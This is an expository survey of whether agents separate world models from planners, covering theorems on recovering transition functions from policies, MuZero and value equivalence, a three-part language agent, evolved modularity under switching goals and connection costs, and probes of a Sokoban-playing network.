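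The figure depends on what the outsider already knows. Harwood and colleagues prove that it is exactly n log₂ m bits when the outsider's starting beliefs don't change if the actions are relabelled, and at most n log₂ m bits in general. For the grid robot, the formula gives 200 bits, but the floor plan contains only 180, so an outsider who knows that the building is a grid can learn at most 180 bits from the policy. Relabelling the moves in one room does change this outsider's beliefs, because "east" means the same direction in every room. How much a nearly optimal policy reveals is still an open question.

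### What observation adds to control

An earlier inequality, from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, concerns what a controller knows about the present state. It limits how much observation can help a controller reduce uncertainty:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it can observe the state X. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without observing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller's action C, which is the number of bits of information the action carries about the state.

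Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, numbered 1 to 4, so its entropy is 2 bits. A controller can turn it by any number of clicks. Turning it blindly leaves all four positions equally likely, so ΔH_open is 0. If a sensor shows whether the dial is in the lower or upper half, the controller can turn it back two clicks whenever it is at 3 or 4. The dial ends up at 1 or 2, with an entropy of 1 bit. The controller has used one bit of observation to remove one bit of uncertainty, the most the inequality allows.

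This controller needs information about the state, but its whole program is one rule for each sensor reading. It has no transition function and doesn't plan. The inequality also covers only a single step and one type of goal, reducing entropy, as Harwood and colleagues note.

The good regulator theorem is also about reducing entropy. Its claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates holds only if a deterministic policy counts as a model, with each state represented by the action the policy assigns to it. Richens and colleagues object that the policy may assign the same action to every state. For example, if every room in a building had a chute to the charger, a robot that always took the chute would leave no uncertainty about where it ended up. Its rule would count as a model of the building, although nobody could use it to predict where any door leads.

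Nayebi notes that constant policies like this can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task takes several coordinated steps. The newer theorems therefore rest on stronger assumptions, which support stronger conclusions. An outsider can predict the world using the transition function that Richens and colleagues recover.

### Two agents with the same behaviour

The extraction algorithm receives only the agent's choices, so it returns the same model for any two agents that make the same choices. It can't distinguish the robot with a map and a search procedure from the robot with a table of moves, or a separated agent from an entangled one that always arrives at the same plan. The theorems therefore establish separation only in the weakest of the three senses, which is that information about the world can be recovered from the agent. Under Wentworth's rule, they don't count as progress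 on the agent structure problem.

These bets require little structure in an agent. A robot could pass every test by looking up its first move in a table, with one bit for each of the million questions, and then wandering at random. It would have no map and no planner, but an outsider could calculate the whole transition function from its table.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model takes. Richens and colleagues do conclude that an agent's activations, the values inside it while it runs, must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but for any one goal, the robot with the table reads a single entry and uses nothing else it knows about the building.

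Nayebi's results on memory constrain the agent's internals more directly. Under further assumptions, any two nearly perfect agents with minimal memories must make the same distinctions, up to an invertible recoding. But such a recoding can scramble a map completely. If one robot stores the 180 doors as a list and another stores an encrypted copy of that list, their memories make the same distinctions, even though only the first has an entry for each door.

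Behaviour also doesn't show whether a mistake comes from the model or the planner. A robot with a perfect map and a poor search procedure might bet badly, and the extraction would return a poor model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that looking inside such an agent could reveal knowledge that their algorithm misses. They can recover the agent's own model, including its errors, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, but this presupposes that the agent has one.

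The theorems do have one consequence for efficiency, which is that an entangled agent can't save storage by knowing less about the world. If the positions of 180 doors, each equally likely to be open or closed, can be inferred from a robot's choices, then the robot's program has to contain at least 180 bits on average, whatever its design. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about training, arguing that model-free methods can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works.

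None of the theorems limits how long the agent takes to choose, so they apply equally to a robot that answers in a millisecond and one that takes a year. A policy can determine the transition function without making it quick to use. The outsider needs about 200,000 questions to recover the function from the grid robot's choices, whereas a robot that stores it can look up any entry in one step. Flint's question is about this difference in computation.

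## MuZero and language agents with separate simulators

Some agents' designers built in a world model as a distinct part, so nobody needs to infer it from the agents' choices. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, a game-playing program called MuZero. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, also searched through possible future moves, but it used rules supplied by its programmers to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules by playing. Its programmers tell it only which moves are legal in the position it actually faces.

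MuZero has three neural networks. An encoder turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and a *prior*, which is a probability for each action. The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined moves and explores the promising branches most.

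### One decision, step by step

Suppose the grid robot runs on MuZero and its battery is nearly empty. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the charger in time and 0 if it doesn't, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the chance of reaching the charger in time from there. The encoder has turned the robot's observations into a hidden state. The robot can go north (prior 0.6) or east (prior 0.4) from its current room. The search has run ten simulations. Seven began with north and had an average value of 0.5, and three began with east and averaged 0.6.

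To choose the first move of the next simulation, the search gives each action a score of about

Q(a) + 1.25 · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's average value so far, P(a) is its prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N is the total number of simulations. The second term is larger for actions that have a high prior but few simulations. North scores 0.80 and east scores 1.00, so the simulation begins with east.

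The search applies the same rule at the next hidden state and continues down the tree until it picks an action it hasn't tried there. The dynamics network predicts the hidden state this action leads to, and the prediction network estimates that state's value, say 0.8. The search adds the new state to the tree and updates the average for each action on the path to it. East now has four simulations with an average of (3 × 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.65.

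MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks a move at random, favouring those the search tried most often. After each real move, it encodes the new observation and starts a new search.

The search passes the dynamics network only a hidden state and an action, and gets back only a reward and a new hidden state. The dynamics network is therefore a module. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that other planning algorithms could use the same interface.

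### A model that serves its planner

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a past game, encodes the first position and feeds the next five actions through the dynamics network. It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

where the sum covers the first position and the five steps after it. (A small extra term discourages large weights.) The target for the reward is what the game actually paid. The target for the value comes from later rewards or the final result, and the target for the prior is how often the search tried each move. Nothing in the loss requires the hidden state to match the true state of the game, or to contain enough information to redraw the board.

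MuZero's model and planner are separate components, but the goal shapes what the model contains. In linear control, by contrast, the best filter doesn't depend on the objective. If the aim of chess became to get oneself checkmated, the rules for moving the pieces would still be correct, but MuZero's dynamics network might have discarded details that mattered only for the new aim.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, was trained model-free and had a median of 1,920%.

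These results don't show how much the separate model and planner contributed. In the closest test, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size to play Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score, but its training objective also differed from MuZero's.

Search also helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in its training. In Atari games, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it just follows its prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the prior had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, which would be amortisation inside an agent that also has a planner.

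### Correct values are enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a partial model can be enough. Many planners use their world model for only one operation. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, they compute

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

with the action a drawn from the policy and the next state s′ from the model. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this operation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that needs only those policies and functions will do equally well with either model, so its designer can choose the cheaper one.

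Suppose the state of a building consists of ten features with two possible values each, such as whether the charger has power, whether the lift is running and whether the lights are on. Only the charger's power affects the robot's reward. Whether the charger has power at the next step depends only on whether it has power now and on what the robot does. Let x be the charger's power and y the other nine features. For any function v that depends only on x,

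Σ p(x′, y′ | x, y, a) v(x′) = Σ p(x′ | x, a) v(x′)

where the first sum is over all values of x′ and y′ and the second is over x′ alone. The two are equal because, for each x′, adding up the probabilities over every y′ leaves just the probability of x′. The full model has 2^10 = 1,024 states, but a model with two states gives the planner exactly the same values.

If the robot has two actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has about 2.1 million entries for the full model and eight for the small one. A planner that works through the whole table to update its values does proportionally less computation with the small model. The gap is much smaller if all ten features evolve independently, because the full model can then consist of ten tables with eight entries each.

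More goals also narrow the gap. If the rewards depend on three of the features, the model may need eight states, and if they depend on all ten, it may need all 1,024. Interactions between features also enlarge the small model. If the charger lost power whenever the lift was running, the model would have to include the lift and whatever determines when it runs.

Grimm and colleagues prove how many value functions are needed to determine the whole model. For the grid robot, each value function gives 400 equations, one for each pair of room and move, if the set of policies covers all four moves. The transition function has 40,000 entries, so 100 value functions determine it if none is a weighted sum of the others. This fits the theorem that agents with a wide enough range of goals must encode the whole transition function.

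They also tested whether value equivalence helps when a model has limited capacity. They collected experience from an agent acting at random in small tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms. They used this same experience to train one model to predict the next state as well as possible and another to be value equivalent, then planned with each. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was low.

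*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to give the correct value of each policy in a chosen set. Even when the set includes every policy, many different models can satisfy this for a fixed reward, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error in these values.

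The model that needs the least compute for a narrow set of goals therefore depends on what the planner needs, even if the model and planner are separate modules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a communications network that uses drones, where a model that accurately predicts users' positions but not when delays will become too long is useless for controlling the network. Conversely, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a small model may be enough for a few policies and value functions but fail as a general simulator.

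This is a weaker kind of mixing than Flint had in mind, because the agent still stores a model behind a clean interface. But an engineer can't build the most computationally efficient model before choosing the goals.

### When the policy changes

In practice, MuZero's model may not even be value equivalent for its own policy. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

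The predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. The errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, since a search can't find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that the policy will do badly.

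To test how well MuZero's model supports search by itself, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value estimates with the results of random play inside the model. The search worked to some extent in the pole task, though far worse than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored MuZero's own prior, the search did better than the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

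In the pole task, He and colleagues found that the prior kept the search close to actions whose results the model predicted well. The planner therefore depends on the prior to avoid actions whose results the model predicts poorly. An engineer could connect MuZero's model to a different planner without modifying anything, but the new planner might perform badly because it explored other actions.

These findings come from three fairly simple tasks without randomness, and He and colleagues caution that other training objectives may produce different results. For example, EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, also trains the model to predict its next hidden state, according to the 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning*.

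Randomness can cause a further problem if the model represents it. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. In training, the model may sample one of these states when the real game reaches the other. The loss then compares the value of one state with the outcome of the other, which pulls both estimates towards 0.5. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that MuZero's loss may therefore fail to recover the correct value function even when the model is perfect. The standard model-free method doesn't have this bias.

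### A language agent in three parts

In a language agent, a large language model chooses actions such as searching the web or running a program. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, divide such an agent into three parts:

- A controller decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without planning.
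- A simulator writes the plan, which describes the present situation, a proposed action, its predicted result, the next action and so on.
- A reactive executor reasons freely about the details and takes the action.

One language model produces the outputs of all three parts as separate stages of its reasoning, so the parts are separated in the text but not in the network's weights. Deng and colleagues call the agent SR²AM. For the larger of its two versions, they collected correct solutions from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and used a language model to add the controller's decisions and the plans. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10,787 of these examples, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

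They compared SR²AM with agents that reason without this structure, agents that have only some of it, and larger general models with the same tools. On 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research, the larger version of SR²AM averaged 71.3% correct on the first attempt, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, averaged 73.2%. MiroThinker, which is the same size as the larger SR²AM but reasons without the structure, averaged 74.2%. It used 11,295 tokens (short fragments of text) of reasoning per task, compared with 5,518 for SR²AM. SR²AM used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than the stronger agents of about its size.

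These agents also differ in how their developers trained them, so the savings may not come from separating world modelling from planning. A better test is to train the same base model on different versions of the same solutions. The results below are from before reinforcement learning and cover 330 questions, with three attempts at each.

| Training text | Correct | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
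| All three parts | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans without the sequence of states and actions | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| A plan at every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No free reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning | 65.3% | 3,844 |

The full division beats DeepSeek's original reasoning by 1.3 percentage points, or about four questions in 330, but uses 28% more tokens, so the comparison holds the model fixed but not the computation. Reinforcement learning then raised the full division's score to 72.8%, but the test doesn't include a model that started from the original reasoning and received the same training.

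Deng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train divided and undivided agents on a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. After 400 steps, the divided agent solved 56.2% of its tasks and the undivided one 47.6%, and the divided agent used 34.1% fewer tokens. However, the undivided agent seems to have started without the supervised examples that the divided one had learned from, which may explain part of the gap.

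Another experiment trained both kinds of agent on supervised examples based on the same teacher model, o4-mini. The divided agents scored 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher. But their examples recorded the output of prompted modules as they worked, whereas GPT-4.1 added the reasoning to the undivided agents' examples afterwards. The reasoning text may therefore have differed in quality as well as structure.

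None of these comparisons isolates the split between world modelling and planning that Flint asked about. SR²AM's simulator proposes actions and predicts their results in the same stretch of text, so its world model and planner are not separate modules. An earlier system, RAP, is closer to MuZero's layout. Deng and colleagues describe it as using a language model to predict each action's result and Monte Carlo tree search to plan.

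### Leaving the division to training

A designer's division may also be the wrong one. Schrittwieser and colleagues call it "potentially problematic" to separate representation learning, model learning and planning, because the agent then can't adjust its representation and model to make planning effective. An agent trained end to end might learn a better division, or work without one. In the experiments on value equivalence, models trained without regard to how the planner would use them led to worse policies, which supports this argument. SR²AM offers some support too, because removing its free reasoning, the part with the least imposed structure, lowered its score by almost 20 points.

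One network can also learn to act and to predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats a policy and a world model as two parts of a single probability distribution. If h is what the agent has seen so far, a is its action and o is the next observation, then

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) · p(o | h, a)

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. If a robot goes east 70% of the time, and going east gets it through the door 90% of the time, the chance of both is 63%. A network that has learned the joint distribution can supply either factor "without requiring separate models", as Zhu puts it. The network may use the same weights to compute both factors, even though the equation separates them.

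Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* contrasts training a separate simulator with ECHO, a method that trains one network both to act and to predict the results. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose commands to type into a computer terminal, while an additional objective trains it to predict what the terminal will print. The network already processes the printed text during reinforcement learning, so the extra objective needs no further trials or passes through the network, whereas a separate simulator would need its own training. But learning to predict the terminal's output doesn't guarantee that the agent will use those predictions to plan.

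End-to-end training doesn't always produce an efficient arrangement either. In Deng and colleagues' comparison of the smaller agents, the undivided agent's reasoning kept getting longer, but its accuracy peaked after 200 steps and then fell. By the end, 22.4% of its attempts had reached the text length limit.

MuZero is only partial evidence for letting training decide how to separate world modelling from planning, because its designers built in the tree search and made the dynamics network a separate component. Training determined what the hidden states contained. Some networks learn to plan without a built-in planner, including one trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

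## Evolved networks under changing goals and wiring costs

Unlike MuZero, evolved systems have no designer, so they can show whether selection alone produces modules. Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity* starts from the puzzle that organisms are highly modular, but genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by copying, mutating and selecting designs on a computer, tend to produce tangled ones. As an example of modularity in organisms, biologists can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes.

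### Goals that keep switching

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon proposed that organisms are modular because their goals vary in a modular way. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks towards either one fixed goal or goals that kept switching but shared the same subproblems. A circuit's goal might switch between "(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)" and "(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true.

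The neural networks received an image of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Each half could contain an "object", which was one of a set of patterns. Under the fixed goal, the network had to output true if both halves contained an object. Under switching goals, the task alternated every few generations between this and outputting true if either half contained one. Kashtan and Alon reported that the fixed goal produced non-modular networks, while switching goals produced networks with one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers.

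The usual measure of modularity is Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) δ(c_i, c_j)

A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 if they aren't, k_i is the number of connections node i has, and m is the total number of connections. The last factor is 1 if both nodes are in the same module and 0 otherwise. Researchers look for the division into modules that gives the highest Q. Two triangles with one connection between them have seven connections, six of which lie inside the triangles. By chance, half of the seven would lie there, so Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If all six nodes are connected to one another, no division scores above 0. Kashtan and Alon used a version of Q that takes random networks as its baseline.

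Q counts connections but doesn't measure what passes along them. Two connections may cancel each other out, and a single connection may carry a lot of information, so a high Q doesn't prove that a part has a narrow interface.

Switching goals favours modular networks because they need few changes at each switch. Suppose one node outputs 1 if the left half contains an object and −1 if it doesn't, and another does the same for the right half. The final node adds the two outputs and a threshold b, and the answer is true if the total is at least 0.

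| Halves with an object | Sum of the two outputs | Answer if b = −1 | Answer if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | true | true |
| One | 0 | false | true |
| Neither | −2 | false | false |

Raising b by one step turns "both" into "either", so a single mutation is enough. A network that mixes the two halves may have to change many weights at once. After each switch, the networks that recover first leave the most copies. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching leads the population to a region where good designs for the different goals lie close together, which seems to correspond to modular networks.

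Evolution can also be much faster when the goal switches than when it stays constant. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) proposes a mechanism for this speed-up, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used a similar eight-pixel task but kept the goal fixed and penalized networks for their connections. The main penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and output had fixed positions, and the program placed the other nodes to minimize this sum. Another version penalized the number of connections instead. The penalty affected selection only 25% of the time, to reflect that performance matters more, but the results were similar when it always applied.

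They ran each treatment 50 times, and in each run 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. To measure adaptation, they took perfect networks from additional runs and switched their goal once.

| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection length |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers on the 256 possible images | 98% | 100% |
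| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

With these mutation rates, about 21 of every 1,000 copies would have the change of threshold described above, which may explain how some networks adapted within three generations. Clune and colleagues suggest that the connection cost also improved performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to get right. They also tested switching goals, which produced at most about as much modularity as the connection cost did, and found that combining the two produced more.

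They then searched for the best-performing network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout the range, including many with high wiring costs and little modularity, but the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs were modular. This comparison has the same form as Flint's question, but the search covered only a sample of possible networks, and wiring cost measures the length of connections rather than the amount of computation.

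The version that penalizes the number of connections is closer to Flint's question, because a network with half as many connections needs about half as many multiplications per decision. It also produced significantly more modular networks than selection for performance alone, which is the most direct evidence here that pressure to save computation can create modules.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the connection cost also raised Q on a task that needs information from all eight pixels together, so some of the increase comes from sparse wiring rather than a division of labour. Second, Clune and colleagues accept the common view that the best tangled design usually outperforms the best modular one. They claim that evolution adapts faster, and may end up with better networks, when something biases it towards modules. Flint asks about the best designs, whether or not evolution can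 find them.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also cause networks to evolve a hierarchy of modules. Without the costs, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

### The search for selection theorems

A *selection theorem* is a theorem about what kind of structure a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth (2021) asked whether evolved agents have separate modules for world models, goals and search. He thought they do if the agents are large and their environments are complex enough, but he had no proof.

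In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, studied modularity with Wentworth as mentor. In *Selection Theorems*, Callum McDougall (2022) says they wanted to find out how to measure modularity and which factors select for it. The team tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment with a simpler rule for choosing parents, but the networks came out non-modular under both fixed and switching goals. They suspected that alternating between the same two goals had selected networks fine-tuned for that one switch, and proposed drawing each new goal from a large set so that no network is evaluated on the same goal twice.

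Clune and colleagues did get modular networks from switching goals, so the failure doesn't refute the original result, but the effect may depend on details. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) found no increase in modularity in simulated gene networks with alternating targets, even when only half of the target changed.

The team also collected other explanations from biology:

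- Specialisation may favour modules even when goals don't vary, because evolution can then improve one function without damaging the others. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), simulated gene networks became more modular after selection began to favour two patterns of activity instead of one.
- Some adaptations may be practically impossible without modules. The team objected that tangled networks should then fail at some tasks, which doesn't seem to happen.
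- Connections may be costly. The team found this plausible for brains but less so for signalling molecules in bacteria.

Another explanation for modularity is the way mutations change connection strengths. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, simulated evolution without connection costs or varying goals. Mutations that added a random number to a connection's strength rarely produced modules, but mutations that multiplied the strength by a random number did produce them if the goal was modular. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 leaves the connection weak, while adding 0.5 does not. Under multiplicative mutations, weak connections therefore tend to stay weak, and the network becomes sparse.

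Wentworth also expected modular designs to lie on broad peaks, where small changes do little harm, and so to be easier for evolution or training to find. However, a calculation in his argument seems to suggest the opposite. Near a peak with two parameters, let a and b be the curvatures and c the interaction between the parameters. The area where performance stays within a fixed distance of the best is proportional to 1/√(ab − c²). For given values of a and b, this area is smallest when the parameters don't interact. If a and b are 1, an interaction of 0.6 makes it 25% larger. The team's early experiments on the eight-pixel task nevertheless seemed to support Wentworth's expectation. This may be because, as he also argued, the parameters inside a module can change in many ways without affecting what passes through its interface.

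### Why ordinary training tends to mix

The puzzle about genetic algorithms also applies to networks trained by gradient descent. The team noted that researchers have reported some modularity in modern networks, but that one such finding disappeared when the researchers used a different measure.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for having more connections, and a standard layer takes the same time to compute whether its weights are zero or not. Many developers add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, called an L2 penalty or weight decay. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't discourage a layer from mixing signals. Suppose a layer passes on two signals. It can use two connections of strength 1, or it can mix the signals through four connections with strengths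 of about 0.707 or −0.707, and the next layer can separate them again. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

| Penalty | Separate signals | Mixed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 2 | 2.83 |
| Number of connections | 2 | 4 |

Qian and colleagues trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The networks mixed the inputs when their neurons had no noise or noise of constant size. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the connections formed four clusters. A penalty that multiplies squared weights by activity had a similar effect without noise. But stronger noise also raised the error in small networks, and the number of training examples needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task.

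Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, compared penalties in networks that learned five related calculations, such as a + b and ab. They scored each weight by how far its importance was concentrated on a single calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of the same strength led to much less specialisation. Even with the L1 penalty, the calculations still largely shared the first layer.

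A theory that leaves out wiring costs can also favour dense networks. In *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures* (2026), the optimal networks connect every unit to every other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles, but that making groups of neurons compete during training produces specialised modules.

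Specialisation can still appear without a penalty on connections. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models as a test case because, unlike brains, they face no metabolic pressure. If they develop a modular organisation, training for performance alone can be enough to produce one. The cause of the specialisation is still unclear. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) followed a language model with 410 million parameters from its first training steps, and found that the way its neurons were divided between tasks changed from the starting pattern only in areas where the model was improving.

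### Where a boundary would form in an agent

None of the evolution experiments involved a world model or a planner, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Suppose the grid robot evolves in a building where the doors stay in place but its destination keeps changing. By Kashtan and Alon's mechanism, the robots that recover fastest after each change will be those that keep what depends on the goal separate from everything else.

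Flint's question is about a slightly different boundary, the one between the map and the search procedure. A general search procedure works for every destination, so, like the map, it doesn't depend on the goal. Switching goals would therefore separate the goal from the rest of the agent, but the map and the search could still be mixed together. Separating those two would also require changing the building, so that the robot needed a new map but could keep its search procedure.

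The mechanism also works only if a new goal requires changes to the network. The evolved networks didn't receive their goal as an input, so mutation had to alter them after every switch. A retargetable robot can change goals without mutation, so selection for fast recovery would no longer favour modules, although the argument from program length might still apply.

A penalty on connections favours dividing a network where little information has to cross. The grid robot's search may read the map 400 times for one decision, so it might take less wiring to store each door's entry beside the part of the search that uses it. The penalty could then favour an agent that mixes its world model with its planner.

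Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested a connection cost in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents moved around small grids, either avoiding obstacles or going to the correct one of two keys. The penalty grew with a connection's strength and length, and the training program periodically moved neurons to shorten the important connections. As the penalty rose, the networks split into modules for different axes of movement, such as left and right or up and down, while average returns fell moderately. In the two-key task, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key. Soligo and colleagues report no split between a world model and a planner, but the agents had little need for either, because they were given each object's position relative to their own and the grids were at most four cells wide.

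## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

An agent can manage without planning on a grid four cells wide, but not in Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

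In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten grid. Training was model-free, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for each step.

The best of these networks, called DRC, keeps its memory in *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the level. To update a square, a layer multiplies the numbers in the three-by-three patch around it by a table of weights, called a *kernel*, and adds up the results. It uses the same kernel on every square. The version that later researchers studied has three layers with 32 channels each, and runs through all three layers three times before every move.

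This network solved 99% of new levels. A rival with a built-in way to simulate future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

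Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so the next step was to examine the network's internals.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and tried to read its plans with *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activations. For each square, they trained one probe to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and another to predict from which side the player would next enter it. Each probe used 32 activations per square to choose among five possible answers, so it had only 160 weights. Both did far better than probes given the level itself, so the network must already have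 done most of the computation needed for these predictions.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps of a level, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. If the player had to stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

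A probe can also pick up information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 where the player could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

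| Layer changed | Player takes the long way | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, but the gap is wide enough to show that the plans help cause the actions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* with their own 1.29-million-parameter copy of the network. A probe could predict its box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network had also learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking in a circle before a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

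However, they found no sign that the network gives each complete plan a value and then picks the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense and may instead gradually improve one plan.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then inspected all 96 channels of the same network. They found that many channels store future moves directly, so researchers can read the moves without a probe. In a channel for "push right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

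The network has 59 of these *path channels*: 20 for the boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the next action, eight mainly mark the positions of targets (some also mark boxes or the player), and 21 have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store two pushes in different directions on the same square when one box has to pass through before another.

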